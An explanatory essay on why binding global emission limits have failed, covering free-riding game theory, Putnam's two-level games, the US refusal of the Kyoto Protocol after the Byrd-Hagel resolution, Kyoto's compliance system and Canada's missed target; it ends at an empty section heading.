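# Domestic climate policy and the failure to agree binding global emission limits

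## What a binding limit on emissions means and why countries resist one

Carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas spreads through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne released in one country warms all the others too. Governments have tried to limit these emissions through domestic laws, such as fuel taxes and caps on industrial emissions, and through treaties. The main treaties are the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992 and two agreements under it, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015. Almost every state has joined the UNFCCC, and many have climate laws of their own, but no treaty sets enforceable limits on the carbon dioxide emissions of all the major emitters.

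### Binding and enforceable

In July 1996 ministers from the UNFCCC's member states met in Geneva and called for "legally binding" emission targets. *Global Climate Change* (Morrissey 1996), a briefing for the US Congress, records a complaint from Australia and New Zealand that nobody had adequately defined the term. The complaint was fair, because people apply the term to treaties, to the targets inside treaties, and sometimes to targets that somebody can enforce.

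A treaty is legally binding if it creates duties under international law for the states that ratify it (that is, agree to be bound by it after signing). The UNFCCC is binding in this sense, since its parties must, for example, publish inventories of their greenhouse gas emissions. But a binding treaty can contain a non-binding target. Parties have a duty to reduce emissions if the wording is "shall reduce", but not if they only "aim" to reduce them. The UNFCCC's one numerical target is an aim, whereas the Kyoto Protocol's targets are duties.

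A binding target may still be unenforceable. A target is enforceable if a state that misses it faces a consequence it cannot easily escape, and climate treaties impose few such consequences. Under the UNFCCC (United Nations, 1992), one state can take another to the International Court of Justice only if both have agreed in advance to accept the court's authority. Otherwise the last step is a conciliation commission, which can only make recommendations. A state that has been a party for three years may also leave on one year's notice, as the US announced in January 2026 that it would.

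Trade law shows how enforcement between states can work. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, the economist Scott Barrett (2008) describes the tariffs that the US placed on imported steel in 2002. The European Union complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose panels found that the tariffs broke its rules. When the US kept them anyway, WTO rules allowed the EU to retaliate. The EU drew up a list of American products to tax, including citrus fruit from Florida, where the previous presidential election had been very close. President George W. Bush dropped the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start in December 2003.

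This worked because trade is bilateral, so the EU could close part of its market to the US alone. In contrast, no government can exclude a country that breaks an emissions limit from the benefits of a stable climate.

### Free riding

Suppose that ten equal countries must each decide whether to cut emissions. A cut costs the country that makes it 5 units and brings a benefit of 1 unit to each of the ten, including that country. Each cut therefore brings the world a total benefit of 10 units at a cost of 5, but the country that makes it has a net loss of 4.

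That loss stays the same whatever the others do. If *k* other countries cut, a country that abstains gets *k*, and a country that cuts gets *k* + 1 − 5, or *k* − 4.

| Other countries that cut | Payoff from cutting | Payoff from abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 |

So each country abstains and ends up with 0, whereas each would have had 5 if all ten had cut. A country does best if it abstains while the other nine cut. Economists call this free riding, because the country benefits from the others' cuts without making its own. The situation is a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which players who each pursue their own interest all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

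In 1988 a conference in Toronto concluded that the world should cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent by 2005, but Barrett reports that they had risen by 32 per cent by 2004. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged to meet the Toronto target on their own, and none did. In 1992 the European Community proposed a tax on carbon and energy on the condition that the other rich countries adopted one too, but dropped the proposal when they refused.

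The ten-country example simplifies the problem. Some emission cuts pay for themselves, as the governments that wrote the UNFCCC acknowledged in its preamble, and a sensible country makes those cuts without a treaty. The difficulty is with the remaining cuts, which cost the country making them more than it gets back.

### Treaties that enforce themselves

A government can tax or fine people who would rather not pay for a public good, but nobody can do this to states. Barrett (1994) starts from this point in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett explains that no state has to join a treaty, and that if a state joins and then breaks its word, there may be nobody able to make it comply. A treaty among sovereign states must therefore be self-enforcing, which means that each party must find it worthwhile to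 join and keep its promises, given what the others would actually do if it didn't.

With these payoffs, a treaty can get some of the ten countries to cut. Suppose its members cut only if at least six countries have joined. With six members, each gets 6 − 5 = 1. If one leaves, the other five lose nothing by stopping, since five cuts are worth 5 to each of them and cost each of them 5. They stop, and the country that left gets 0 instead of 1, so all six stay in. The four outsiders get 6 each without cutting, and none wants to join, because a seventh member would get only 2.

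If the treaty required all ten countries to join, the threat to call everything off would not be credible. If one country refused, the other nine would still gain 4 each by going ahead without it, so they would be tempted to rewrite the treaty, and the holdout can work this out in advance.

If the benefit of each cut rises from 1 to 2, three members are enough for each to gain (3 × 2 − 5 = 1). Because any three would keep cutting without the others, a fourth member can leave without the treaty collapsing. The treaty therefore shrinks from six members to three, even though the gain from full cooperation triples from 5 to 15 per country. Barrett reaches a similar result in general form, and calls it depressing that cooperation is often hardest where there is most to gain from it. Deterring free riders in those cases takes stiff penalties, which are hard to believe as threats because they usually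 hurt the countries that impose them.

There are two serious objections to this pessimistic view. The first comes from game theory itself. Countries meet year after year, and patient players who expect to meet again can in principle sustain almost any bargain by threatening to stop cooperating with anyone who cheats. Barrett replies that this result assumes the players cannot renegotiate. Real parties can and often do, and the result then no longer holds in general for three or more players. The second objection is that states comply with nearly all the treaties they join, perhaps because a reputation for cheating would make it harder to get future deals. But they may also mostly sign treaties that require only what they would have done anyway. And a state that dislikes its obligations can leave, so good compliance among the remaining members doesn't show that a treaty could hold them to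 obligations they found burdensome.

Barrett concludes from this that climate treaties face a trade-off. A treaty has to attract wide participation, secure compliance and demand deep cuts all at once, and achieving only one or two of these is easy. The UNFCCC had nearly every country in the world as a party and, by his account, perfect compliance, but it did not require any of them to meet a particular level of emissions. If negotiators add penalties, the parties may weaken the targets to avoid ever incurring them. Deeper targets may cause the treaty to lose members, and factories and their emissions can then move to the countries outside it, an effect known as carbon leakage.

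If a climate treaty cannot have both wide participation and deep cuts, Barrett leaned in his earlier article towards a "broad but shallow" treaty over a "narrow but deep" one, since the total cost of a given reduction falls as more countries take part. By 2008 he preferred separate but linked agreements for particular gases and industries, each enforced in whatever way suited it.

### Putnam's two-level game

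In these examples, each country acts as a single person. Real negotiators have a legislature at home, and a country that gains 5 from a treaty may contain a coal region that loses heavily. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) describes international bargaining as a two-level game. At Level I, the negotiators bargain with each other. At Level II, each negotiator takes the draft home, where the people whose consent it needs accept or reject it. They cannot amend it without reopening the bargaining abroad. Putnam uses "ratification" more loosely than lawyers do, to cover any domestic decision the deal depends on, such as whether trade unions will cooperate.

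Putnam's central concept is the win-set, the set of all possible international agreements that would win the necessary majority at home in a yes-or-no vote. A deal is possible only if the parties' win-sets overlap. If one parliament will accept a treaty only with cuts of at least 15 per cent, and another will accept nothing above 10, no treaty can satisfy both, however skilled the negotiators are.

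Putnam also distinguishes voluntary from involuntary defection. A government defects voluntarily when it could keep its promise but chooses not to, as a free rider does. It defects involuntarily when its negotiator makes an agreement in good faith but cannot get it ratified. Foreign governments may find it hard to tell the two apart, and a negotiator has good reason to present a voluntary defection as an involuntary one.

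A small win-set is risky but also useful. During the Panama Canal talks, the US Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. The US Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 can block a treaty when all 100 are present. *Why the United States did not become a party to the Kyoto Protocol* (Hovi, Sprinz and Bang, 2010) quotes Putnam's observation that the American system strengthens US negotiators but also raises the odds of involuntary defection.

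Domestic politics can also help governments reach a deal. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, President Jimmy Carter promised to lift controls on US oil prices, a step Congress had long resisted, while Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies. The governments kept almost all of their pledges. Putnam found that a minority within each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and that the summit gave that minority the leverage to win. On his account, foreign pressure would not have been enough without this domestic support.

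### The UNFCCC of 1992

Governments adopted the UNFCCC in May 1992 and opened it for signature at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro the following month. It entered into force in March 1994. Its objective is to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that avoids dangerous interference with the climate, but it does not specify that level. It also set up the yearly conference of the parties, or COP, where most of the later bargaining has taken place.

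All parties must report their emissions and draw up programmes to limit climate change. The Annex I countries, which are the industrialised countries plus Russia and other former communist states, must also adopt policies that limit their emissions. One sub-paragraph recognises that a return to "earlier levels" of emissions by the end of the decade would be helpful, but doesn't specify the level. The next obliges the Annex I countries to send in detailed information on their policies, "with the aim of returning individually or jointly to their 1990 levels", but gives no date for the return. The word "shall" applies to sending the information, not to reaching 1990 levels.

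Sue Biniaz, the US government's lead climate lawyer for nearly three decades, told Harvard Law School's Environmental and Energy Law Program that the key issue in American politics at the time was whether the convention's emissions target would be legally binding. President George H. W. Bush's administration was split over how much to promise. Republicans in the administration and the Senate could accept the convention because its target was not binding. They also wanted some assurance that any later agreement with binding targets would come back to the Senate, and they got one, though Biniaz says it was not ironclad. Democrats were less happy because they thought the target was too weak. The Senate then approved the convention by voice vote, essentially unanimously.

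The soft wording put the convention inside what Putnam calls the American win-set, the range of agreements that could be ratified at home. In Barrett's terms, it increased participation by requiring less of each country. At the Geneva meeting in 1996, ministers conceded, in a declaration that Morrissey reprints, that many Annex I countries would need to do more to return to 1990 emission levels by 2000.

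The split between Annex I and other countries rests on the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", which has shaped every climate negotiation since. All countries share the duty to protect the climate, but they do not owe the same effort, and developed countries should take the lead. The preamble gives three reasons: developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions, emissions per person in developing countries were still low, and developing countries' share of emissions would have to grow as they developed. Elsewhere, the convention calls economic development and ending poverty the "first and overriding priorities" of developing countries, and links what they do under it to the money and technology that developed countries provide.

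Few governments dispute that a poor country should do less than a rich one. The problem is that the convention assigns commitments by a list of countries instead of scaling them to each country's wealth. A developing country may volunteer for the Annex I commitments, and the parties may amend the list with the approval of the country concerned, but no rule adds a country when it becomes richer or its emissions grow.

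### The Berlin Mandate of 1995

The parties held their first conference, COP1, in Berlin from 28 March to 7 April 1995. They had to review whether the Annex I commitments were adequate and concluded that they were not. Their decision, known as the Berlin Mandate, opened negotiations on "a protocol or another legal instrument" for the years after 2000, to be ready for adoption at COP3 in 1997. The instrument was to set numerical limits and reductions for the Annex I countries by dates such as 2005, 2010 and 2020. The most ambitious proposal under consideration came from an alliance of small island states, which wanted those countries to cut emissions to 20 per cent below 1990 levels by 2005.

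The mandate ruled out new commitments for all other countries. Developing countries had refused to accept binding cuts. According to India Water Portal's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change COP-1*, they argued that rich countries bore the historical responsibility, while they themselves had poverty to deal with and less money to pay for reductions.

If four countries in the ten-country example must cut emissions and six need not, the four get 4 − 5 = −1 each, which is worse than having no treaty, and the six get 4 each. A developing country would answer that the example begins today and treats the ten as equals, when some of them grew rich by filling the atmosphere with greenhouse gases. That is a good argument about fairness, but it doesn't change what the four gain by rejecting the treaty.

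US officials defended the mandate in terms similar to the convention's, pointing out that different duties for different countries had been part of the agreement since 1992 and were a way to get developing countries to report their emissions at all. According to Morrissey, critics in Washington replied that the arrangement could put American firms at a disadvantage and had no provision for moving developing countries into Annex I as their economies grew. The Clinton administration had accepted the mandate against the advice of several members of Congress, and Hovi and colleagues report that its acceptance caused anger in the Senate.

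## The Byrd-Hagel resolution and the American refusal of the Kyoto Protocol

The US signed the Kyoto Protocol in November 1998 but never ratified it. More than a year earlier, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against signing such a treaty. Its sponsors were Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. President Bill Clinton's negotiators therefore knew the Senate's terms before they went to Kyoto, but the treaty they agreed to there didn't meet those terms.

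### An energy tax and an angry Senate

Clinton first tried to act at home. In 1993 his administration proposed an energy tax, known as the Btu tax after the British thermal unit, a measure of heat. It failed in Congress, and politicians from farming and coal states kept citing it as a warning. *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), the Congressional Record's transcript of that year's debate, contains several examples. Senator Pat Roberts of Kansas cited a university study estimating that the tax would cost a Kansas farmer between $1,311 and $4,531, depending on location. Mitch McConnell of Kentucky pointed out that such a tax falls hardest on coal. Hagel said the American Farm Bureau regarded the climate treaty as an indirect way to impose a Btu tax.

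The Berlin Mandate of 1995 made matters worse by ruling out new commitments for developing countries. In March 1995, members of a House committee had asked for assurances that the US would not sign a treaty that left out any major emitter, but the administration accepted the mandate anyway. Hovi and colleagues trace the idea of a Senate resolution to senators' feeling that nobody was listening to them. Congressional observers attended the climate talks and had close contact with the US team, so the senators were probably complaining more about a lack of influence than a lack of information.

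At COP2 in 1996, the Clinton administration proposed binding targets, which American negotiators had blocked in 1992. Tamura (2005), in *Climate Change and the Credibility of International Commitments*, describes strong reactions from Congress and industry. That November, 18 farming and food organisations wrote to Clinton asking the administration to withdraw its support for binding limits until scientists agreed more firmly that such limits were justified. They added that if the administration ignored their concerns, they might take them to Congress when the treaty came up for ratification.

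### The resolution of 25 July 1997

Under the resolution, the US should not sign any protocol that gave Annex I countries new commitments to limit their emissions unless the protocol also gave developing countries "new specific scheduled commitments" within the same compliance period. The US should also not sign any protocol that would seriously harm its economy.

Byrd-Hagel was a sense-of-the-Senate resolution, a formal statement of opinion without legal force, so Clinton could still sign a treaty that failed its two conditions. But ratification needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate. With all 100 senators present, at least 62 of the 95 who had voted for the resolution would have had to vote for such a treaty.

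The senators debated for two hours on a Friday. Roberts, who had two minutes, grumbled that colleagues wanted to catch their planes at noon.

Hagel thought scientists had not established that global warming was a problem, and that even if it was, a treaty exempting more than 130 countries would not solve it. He quoted a draft study for the Department of Energy on six large industries, including steel, aluminium and cement. Its main finding was that limits would move output, jobs and emissions to countries outside the treaty.

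Byrd, in contrast, thought that human activity was probably changing the climate and wanted to act at once. He called the Berlin Mandate a "blunder" because it gave developing countries a "free pass", but he did not ask them to make the same cuts as the US. He thought their commitments could start small and grow over five, seven or ten years, as long as they were binding from the beginning.

Other senators read the text differently. John Kerry of Massachusetts understood "the same compliance period" to allow a developing country two, three, five or more extra years to reach a goal. Trent Lott, the majority leader, thought it required the same regulations at the same time. Jon Kyl of Arizona complained that it was ambiguous, and opposed binding limits on the US in any case. Kerry also reported Byrd's assurance that the resolution left room for emissions trading, in which countries or firms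 buy and sell permits to emit. Hagel then told the chamber he opposed emissions trading in any form.

Tim Wirth, the under secretary of state who spoke for the administration on climate, had already told a Senate committee that Byrd's text was "largely on the button", according to Senator Max Baucus of Montana. That view was defensible, given how loosely some senators read the text. The vote showed that a treaty with no commitments from developing countries would fail. It was much less clear from the vote which commitments would be enough, since senators who wanted a workable treaty had voted the same way as those who wanted no treaty.

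### Kyoto, the signature and the repudiation

At COP3 in Kyoto in December 1997, the US delegation offered to return emissions to 1990 levels, while the EU wanted a cut of 15 per cent. Hovi and colleagues report that the Americans held to their position until Vice President Al Gore arrived and told them to be more flexible. The US eventually accepted a target of 7 per cent below 1990 levels, averaged over 2008 to 2012, while the EU accepted 8 per cent and Japan 6. In return, the EU agreed to let countries trade emission permits, earn credits for projects abroad and count some of the carbon that their forests absorbed.

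Developing countries refused to accept limits of their own. The American negotiators went along with the deal anyway. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2017), their only alternative was to wreck it, and they hoped to overcome the opposition at home later.

The administration then looked for developing countries that would volunteer to accept emission targets. It had no immediate success with China and others, but at COP4 in Buenos Aires in November 1998 President Carlos Menem announced that Argentina would accept one. The US signed the protocol within 24 hours. Argentina spent the next year working with American advisers on a target that would limit its emissions relative to the size of its economy.

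Signing the protocol went against the resolution, in which senators had advised against signing such a treaty. But Clinton never sent it to the Senate for ratification. One American told Hovi and colleagues that the White House would not submit the protocol without commitments from key developing countries, "because we knew it was going to be shredded".

George W. Bush opposed the protocol in the 2000 presidential campaign but promised a law to limit carbon dioxide from American sources. In March 2001, two months after taking office, he rejected the protocol and dropped the promise. His objections closely followed the resolution. He wrote that the protocol exempted 80 per cent of the world, including China and India, and would seriously harm the US economy, and he cited the Senate's 95 to 0 vote for the resolution. The protocol took effect without the US in 2005.

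### Why negotiators made a deal the Senate would reject

On Putnam's theory of two-level games, the American refusal should not have happened, because negotiators consider only agreements that they can expect every country to ratify. To find out which of the theory's assumptions had failed, Hovi and colleagues interviewed nine Germans, eight Norwegians and nine Americans who had taken part in the climate negotiations or followed them closely. Most of the 26 interviews took place in 2008, and each lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewers first asked an open question about why the US had stayed out, and only then read out three explanations of their own and asked for comments.

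The theory assumes that negotiators know what other countries' legislatures will accept. Perhaps they didn't, and thought the Senate was bluffing. Many interviewees thought there was some truth in this. A German recalled a general but false belief that a determined president could override the Senate. Another said that Europeans had dismissed the resolution because parliaments pass resolutions all the time. An American thought that the White House had also been too optimistic, expecting to win senators over through side agreements with the larger developing countries.

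Byrd gave the sceptical Europeans some support in 2003, when he described the resolution as an effort to strengthen the negotiators' position. He had said much the same in the 1997 debate, but had also warned in that speech that "mere promises" would not get past the Senate. A Norwegian interviewee observed that a demand used as a bargaining chip can also be sincere. Others doubted that anyone had been fooled, since nearly every delegation knew about the resolution. One American added that Clinton's relations with Congress were too bad for the two to have coordinated a bluff.

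The theory also assumes that governments judge an agreement on its own merits. Hovi and colleagues asked whether the Europeans had instead preferred an ambitious treaty without the US to a weak one with it, in the hope that American governments would join later. Some Germans partly agreed. Their ministers had to defend the result to green voters, and one interviewee said that they would have been in "big trouble" with something far weaker. The treaty could also enter into force without the US. It required ratification by 55 countries, including Annex I members that together accounted for 55 per cent of all Annex I carbon dioxide emissions.

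Most interviewees rejected the idea. The Europeans had conceded too much to the Americans for it to be plausible, and few people at Kyoto thought a treaty without the US would be worth much. One Norwegian remembered being very surprised when the EU later decided to carry on alone. Two interviewees said the argument about long-term benefits became popular only after Bush's repudiation, mostly as a way for environmentalists to rationalise it.

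Finally, the theory assumes that negotiators have no policy preferences of their own. The remaining explanation is that the Clinton administration had given up on the Senate before Kyoto and wanted a treaty that would make it look climate-friendly with little sacrifice. Interviewees pointed to Gore's intervention and to the lack of any strategy for winning Senate approval. One American said that hundreds of people worked on the international talks, with no comparable effort on policy at home. A German described the administration's attitude as "who cares?", since it could always blame the Republicans.

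Others found this cynical and argued that Clinton and Gore cared about climate change, kept looking for a version that the Senate could ratify, and set up a White House task force to build support. One American saw no political gain for Clinton in signing. Hovi and colleagues also object that a president who wanted to blame the Republicans would have sent them the treaty and made them vote it down. One German answered that the Monica Lewinsky scandal had made it hard for Clinton to approach the Senate.

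This last explanation received the most support overall, especially from Germans and Americans, and also the harshest criticism. The idea that negotiators misjudged the Senate came a fairly close second and did best among the Norwegians. The idea that Europeans preferred to go ahead without the US came a distant third.

These interviews are good evidence of what the interviewees themselves believed. A European delegate can testify directly to having ignored the resolution, for example. The interviews are much weaker evidence of other people's motives, and the most popular explanation is a claim about what Clinton and Gore intended. The interviewees included neither of them, no senators and nobody from a developing country. They were also recalling events from about ten years earlier, knowing the outcome, and the Europeans had some reason to like an account that blamed Washington. The interviews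 sensibly began with an open question, because people may agree with a ready-made explanation when they hear one. The answers to that question already drew on parts of the three explanations, usually the bluff or the wish to look climate-friendly.

These explanations are compatible. An administration can hope for side deals with developing countries, doubt that they will come, and still enjoy the credit for signing. Tamura criticizes the administration for trying to bring an international solution home before there was a domestic consensus for it, a criticism that applies whatever Clinton intended.

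### The cost of the target and the power to block it

The Senate's rules can explain only part of the American refusal, because governments elsewhere also faced opposition to the protocol. Harrison and Sundstrom (2007), in *The Comparative Politics of Climate Change*, compare the US and Australia, which had not ratified by then, with the EU, Japan, Canada and Russia, which had. They find that the formal targets are a poor guide to how much effort each country needed to meet them. Russian emissions had collapsed along with the Soviet economy, Germany had closed inefficient East German plants, and Britain was replacing coal with gas, while American emissions were well above their 1990 level and rising.

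A better measure is how far each country had to cut emissions below "business as usual", the level it expected in 2010 without new climate policies. The figures below come from the study's conference draft.

| | Kyoto target, relative to 1990 | Expected cut below business as usual | Ratified by May 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 0% | none | yes |
| EU (15 members) | −8% | about 3–9% | yes |
| Japan | −6% | about 12% | yes |
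| Canada | −6% | 29% | yes |
| Australia | +8% | 14–29% | no |
| US | −7% | 31% | no |

The American figure comes from a 2002 US government report, written after Bush had rejected the protocol, so it may not match what Clinton's negotiators expected in 1997. But economic models from the time also suggested that the US had made an expensive bargain. Harrison and Sundstrom averaged the results of a 1998 international comparison of 13 models. The expected loss was about $200 per person per year in the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and about $100 in the EU and Japan, even if rich countries could trade permits with each other. Each tonne was cheaper to cut in the US, but the country had more tonnes to cut and its economy relied more on cheap fossil fuels.

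The compromise at Kyoto had widened this gap. The Americans accepted a deeper cut, which would cost them money, while the Europeans accepted emissions trading, which they disliked on principle but which made their own target cheaper to meet. Stuart Eizenstat, who led the US delegation, told Harrison and Sundstrom that the deal had looked good because the American percentage was close to those of Japan and the EU. However, meeting these similar targets would have required very different amounts of work.

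Canada ratified the protocol although it faced nearly as large a cut as the US and similar opposition from business, so cost does not explain why the two countries chose differently. They did so because their institutions differed. Prime Minister Jean Chrétien could in effect decide alone, while American opponents could block the treaty at many points. Besides the Senate vote, there were clauses that Congress attached to various bills to stop officials from taking steps that might look like carrying out the protocol. Harrison and Sundstrom also found that voter concern could overcome such obstacles, but American voters were less concerned. In a 2003 survey, 31 per cent of Americans called climate change a very serious problem, compared with 54 per cent of Germans. Six cases are too few to separate these influences cleanly, but comparing Canada and the US is useful because their economies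 were so alike.

The Global Climate Coalition, a powerful industry lobbying group, ran large campaigns in the United States against a binding protocol, and Tamura presents the Byrd-Hagel resolution as the outcome of this wider domestic opposition. Harrison and Sundstrom add that fossil fuel interests funded most of the Americans who disputed climate science. European business was divided, and the oil companies BP, Shell and OMV supported ratification.

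It is hard to say how many Senate votes the lobbying changed. McConnell's state, Kentucky, had 25,000 jobs tied to coal, and he probably would have worried about them without any lobbying. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, also opposed the treaty and predicted a loss of 1.25 to 1.5 million jobs. The politician Jack Kemp, drawing on a consultancy's estimate, put the loss at 250,000, and Senator Wendell Ford of Kentucky spoke of 600,000 a year. The wide range suggests that nobody knew how many jobs would be lost. The administration had promised its own economic model for more than a year, but Hagel said that its chief economist, Janet Yellen, then admitted the effort had failed. This left no official estimate to compare with the opponents' figures.

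### Whether the senators had a point

The resolution's defenders argued that a treaty without China and India would cost the US a great deal and achieve little. Baucus, who wanted a treaty, said that rich countries produced about 60 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions and that nobody could solve a problem by addressing only 60 per cent of it. Kyl argued that a dollar spent on pollution control would achieve more in a developing country. Several senators warned that China would overtake the US as the largest emitter by 2015. Their forecast was too cautious, as Harrison and Sundstrom wrote in 2007 that this might happen that year.

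The usual reply is that rich countries had already agreed to go first, in a convention the Senate had approved. Patty Murray of Washington state, who voted for the resolution, accepted that rich countries had emitted more per person and could better afford the cost. Wirth compared the world to a rowing boat in which the US should pull a heavier oar at the start, and McConnell replied that a boat rowed that way goes in circles.

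Wirth's argument seems the stronger one on fairness. Rich countries had not yet gone first in any meaningful sense. McConnell himself noted that all but two would miss the voluntary goal of returning to 1990 emissions by 2000, the US by about 10 per cent. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask why China should accept binding limits before rich countries had met a voluntary goal.

The case for rich countries going first is weaker as an argument about results. Going first only helps the climate if others follow, and neither the Berlin Mandate nor the protocol committed developing countries to do so. Byrd's version of the resolution addressed this while keeping the principle, since poorer countries would have started with easier commitments. Clinton's officials also asked developing countries only to slow the growth of their emissions, not to cut them, but those countries refused.

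The claim that factories and their emissions would simply move abroad was probably too strong. The Department of Energy's draft study covered only six industries, most of them heavy users of energy. Power stations, cars and homes also burn large amounts of fuel, and they can't easily move abroad.

The exemption for China and India was one obstacle, but for many senators the cost of cutting emissions was a sufficient objection, whatever China did. If the exemption had been the only obstacle, Congress could have limited emissions at home while it waited for a better treaty. Instead, federal policy relied on research spending, subsidies and voluntary programmes. In 2002 Bush set a goal of cutting emissions per unit of economic output by 18 per cent over ten years, when officials expected a fall of 14 per cent without any new policy. Total emissions would still have grown by 12 per cent.

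### The resolution after Kyoto

The resolution applied to any later climate agreement as well as to Kyoto. Biniaz (2018), in *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?*, argues that it influenced the climate policies of Clinton, Bush and Barack Obama. Bush began climate talks several years after rejecting Kyoto, and Biniaz writes in Opinio Juris' *Trump vs. International Law* (2018) that these talks contributed to the Copenhagen Accord of 2009 and the Paris Agreement of 2015. Obama then sought an agreement that would not need the Senate's consent. *Paris Agreement on Climate Change* links this aim to the American preference for pledge and review, in which each country sets its own target and the others examine it.

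Some members of Congress objected to being left out. The Congressional Research Service lists four resolutions from 2015 calling for the Paris Agreement to go to the Senate as a treaty, none of which advanced. Biniaz finds it curious that when the Trump administration considered in 2017 whether to stay in the agreement, the Byrd-Hagel resolution seems to have played no part in its deliberations or the Senate's.

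The Byrd-Hagel resolution would have been useful to supporters of the Paris Agreement. Under that agreement, China and India submit climate pledges just as the US does, which addresses the complaint that united the Senate in 1997. Byrd might still have objected, since he had asked for binding commitments from every major emitter, and the Paris Agreement does not oblige any country to meet its target.

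## Canada's missed Kyoto target and the treaty's penalties

Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002, missed its target by a wide margin and left the treaty on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the target period ended. It incurred no penalty, although the protocol had an elaborate system for dealing with countries that exceeded their limits.

### How the protocol took effect

The protocol could take effect only after 55 ratifications, including Annex I countries that together produced at least 55 per cent of Annex I carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The emissions condition was the harder one to meet. The official table printed with UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol* puts the US share at about 36 per cent. After President Bush rejected the treaty, it could not take effect if countries with more than another 9 per cent stayed out. Russia's share was about 17 per cent, so Russia could block it alone.

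Russia had little to fear from the protocol because its emissions were already far below its target. Yet it ratified only in 2004, arguably in exchange for EU support for its bid to join the World Trade Organization (Morel and Shishlov, 2014, *Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol*). The protocol took effect on 16 February 2005. The 55 per cent rule kept the treaty from taking effect without most of the big emitters, but it also gave the last big emitter needed to meet the threshold a strong bargaining position.

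### The compliance system

Each country with a target received a fixed number of allowances for 2008 to 2012, each covering one tonne of emissions. It had to end the period with enough allowances or credits to cover its emissions for those years. A country that ran short could buy allowances from a country with a surplus, or credits from projects that cut emissions abroad, either in developing countries (the Clean Development Mechanism) or in other countries with targets (joint implementation).

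A Compliance Committee of 20 people dealt with problems. Ten sat in a facilitative branch, which gave advice, and ten in an enforcement branch, which could impose consequences. (The Paris Agreement's compliance committee has no such power.) Members of the enforcement branch needed legal experience and served as individuals, not as delegates of their governments. UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005) sets out how a case would go:

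1. A team of experts reviews the country's emissions for the last year of the period. The country then has 100 days to buy any allowances or credits it lacks.
2. If it is still short, the review team or another country can bring a case. The country may submit a written defence and ask for a hearing, normally in public.
3. The enforcement branch decides by a three-quarters majority, which must include a majority of the members from Annex I countries and a majority of the others. The whole process takes about 35 weeks, by the estimate in UNFCCC's *An Introduction to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Mechanism*.
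4. If the branch finds against the country, it declares this publicly and suspends the country's right to sell allowances. For each tonne over the limit, it deducts 1.3 tonnes from the country's allowances for the next period. The country has three months to submit a plan for meeting its next target.
5. The country can appeal to the other parties, but only on the ground that the branch denied it due process. Overturning the decision takes three-quarters of the votes.

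Suppose a country may emit 2,500 million tonnes over five years and emits 2,600 million. If it doesn't buy 100 million allowances or credits in time, 130 million tonnes are deducted from its allowance for the next period. The extra 30 million is like interest of about 5.4 per cent a year over five years. Whether the country ever makes up the 130 million tonnes depends on what it does next.

| The country's next step | Allowances in the second period (millions) |
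|---|---|
| Accepts the same limit again | 2,500 − 130 = 2,370 |
| Negotiates a looser limit of 2,630 | 2,630 − 130 = 2,500 |
| Accepts no second limit | none, so there is nothing to deduct |
| Leaves the treaty | none, so there is nothing to deduct |

The penalty hurts a country only if it accepts a second target, which no one can force it to do. Raising the rate from 1.3 to 3 wouldn't help, because a country without a second target would still lose nothing.

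Losing the right to sell allowances also isn't much of a threat to a country that has just run out of them. It matters more to sellers such as Ukraine, which had a huge surplus and was earning money from it when its emissions reports proved incomplete. Ukraine lost the right to transfer credits in late 2011 and regained it in 2012. The system could therefore put pressure on a country that wanted to keep trading, but Canada had traded little.

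The penalties for missing the emission targets were also arguably not legally binding, although the targets themselves were. Under Article 18 of the protocol, any procedure with binding consequences required an amendment, which each country would have had to ratify. In 2005 the parties adopted the penalty procedures by an ordinary decision and agreed to consider an amendment later, as Saudi Arabia had proposed, but they never adopted one.

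### Why Canada missed its target

Canada's Kyoto target was 6 per cent below its 1990 emissions, or about 556 million tonnes a year. In 2008 it emitted 735 million tonnes, 24 per cent more than in 1990.

Prime Minister Jean Chrétien was able to ratify the protocol almost alone, but he needed the provinces to carry it out. Canadian provinces own their natural resources and control much of energy policy, and signing a treaty gives the federal government no extra power over provincial matters. Provincial interests also differed greatly. In 2012 Alberta, the centre of the oil industry, had 11 per cent of Canada's population and produced 36 per cent of its emissions. It emitted 64 tonnes per person, compared with 12 in Ontario and under 10 in Quebec, which has abundant hydroelectric power.

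Alberta led the opposition to ratification, while Quebec and Manitoba supported it. Chrétien's government avoided a confrontation because federal politicians remembered the National Energy Program of 1980, an attempt to control oil prices and revenues that had turned much of western Canada against the federal government. Around the time of ratification, the government promised large industrial emitters that cutting emissions would cost them no more than 15 Canadian dollars a tonne. In 2004 it asked each Canadian to cut a tonne of emissions voluntarily, in a campaign called the One Tonne Challenge. Meanwhile, companies were expanding oil sands production in Alberta, which takes a lot of energy. Officials forecast that emissions from upgrading and refining heavy oil would more than double between 2004 and 2010.

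The constitution was probably less of an obstacle than it seemed. In 2021 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a federal price on carbon over the objections of several provinces, including Alberta. The governments of the early 2000s might have won a similar case, but they did not want the fight. Canada had never fully ratified the protocol in Putnam's broad sense of ratification, which here would include the cooperation of the provinces.

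Stephen Harper, a Conservative from Alberta, became prime minister in early 2006. In a 2002 fundraising letter, he had called Kyoto a "socialist scheme" to take money from rich countries. His government announced it would not try to meet the target and promised a "made in Canada" policy instead.

### The implementation act and the courts

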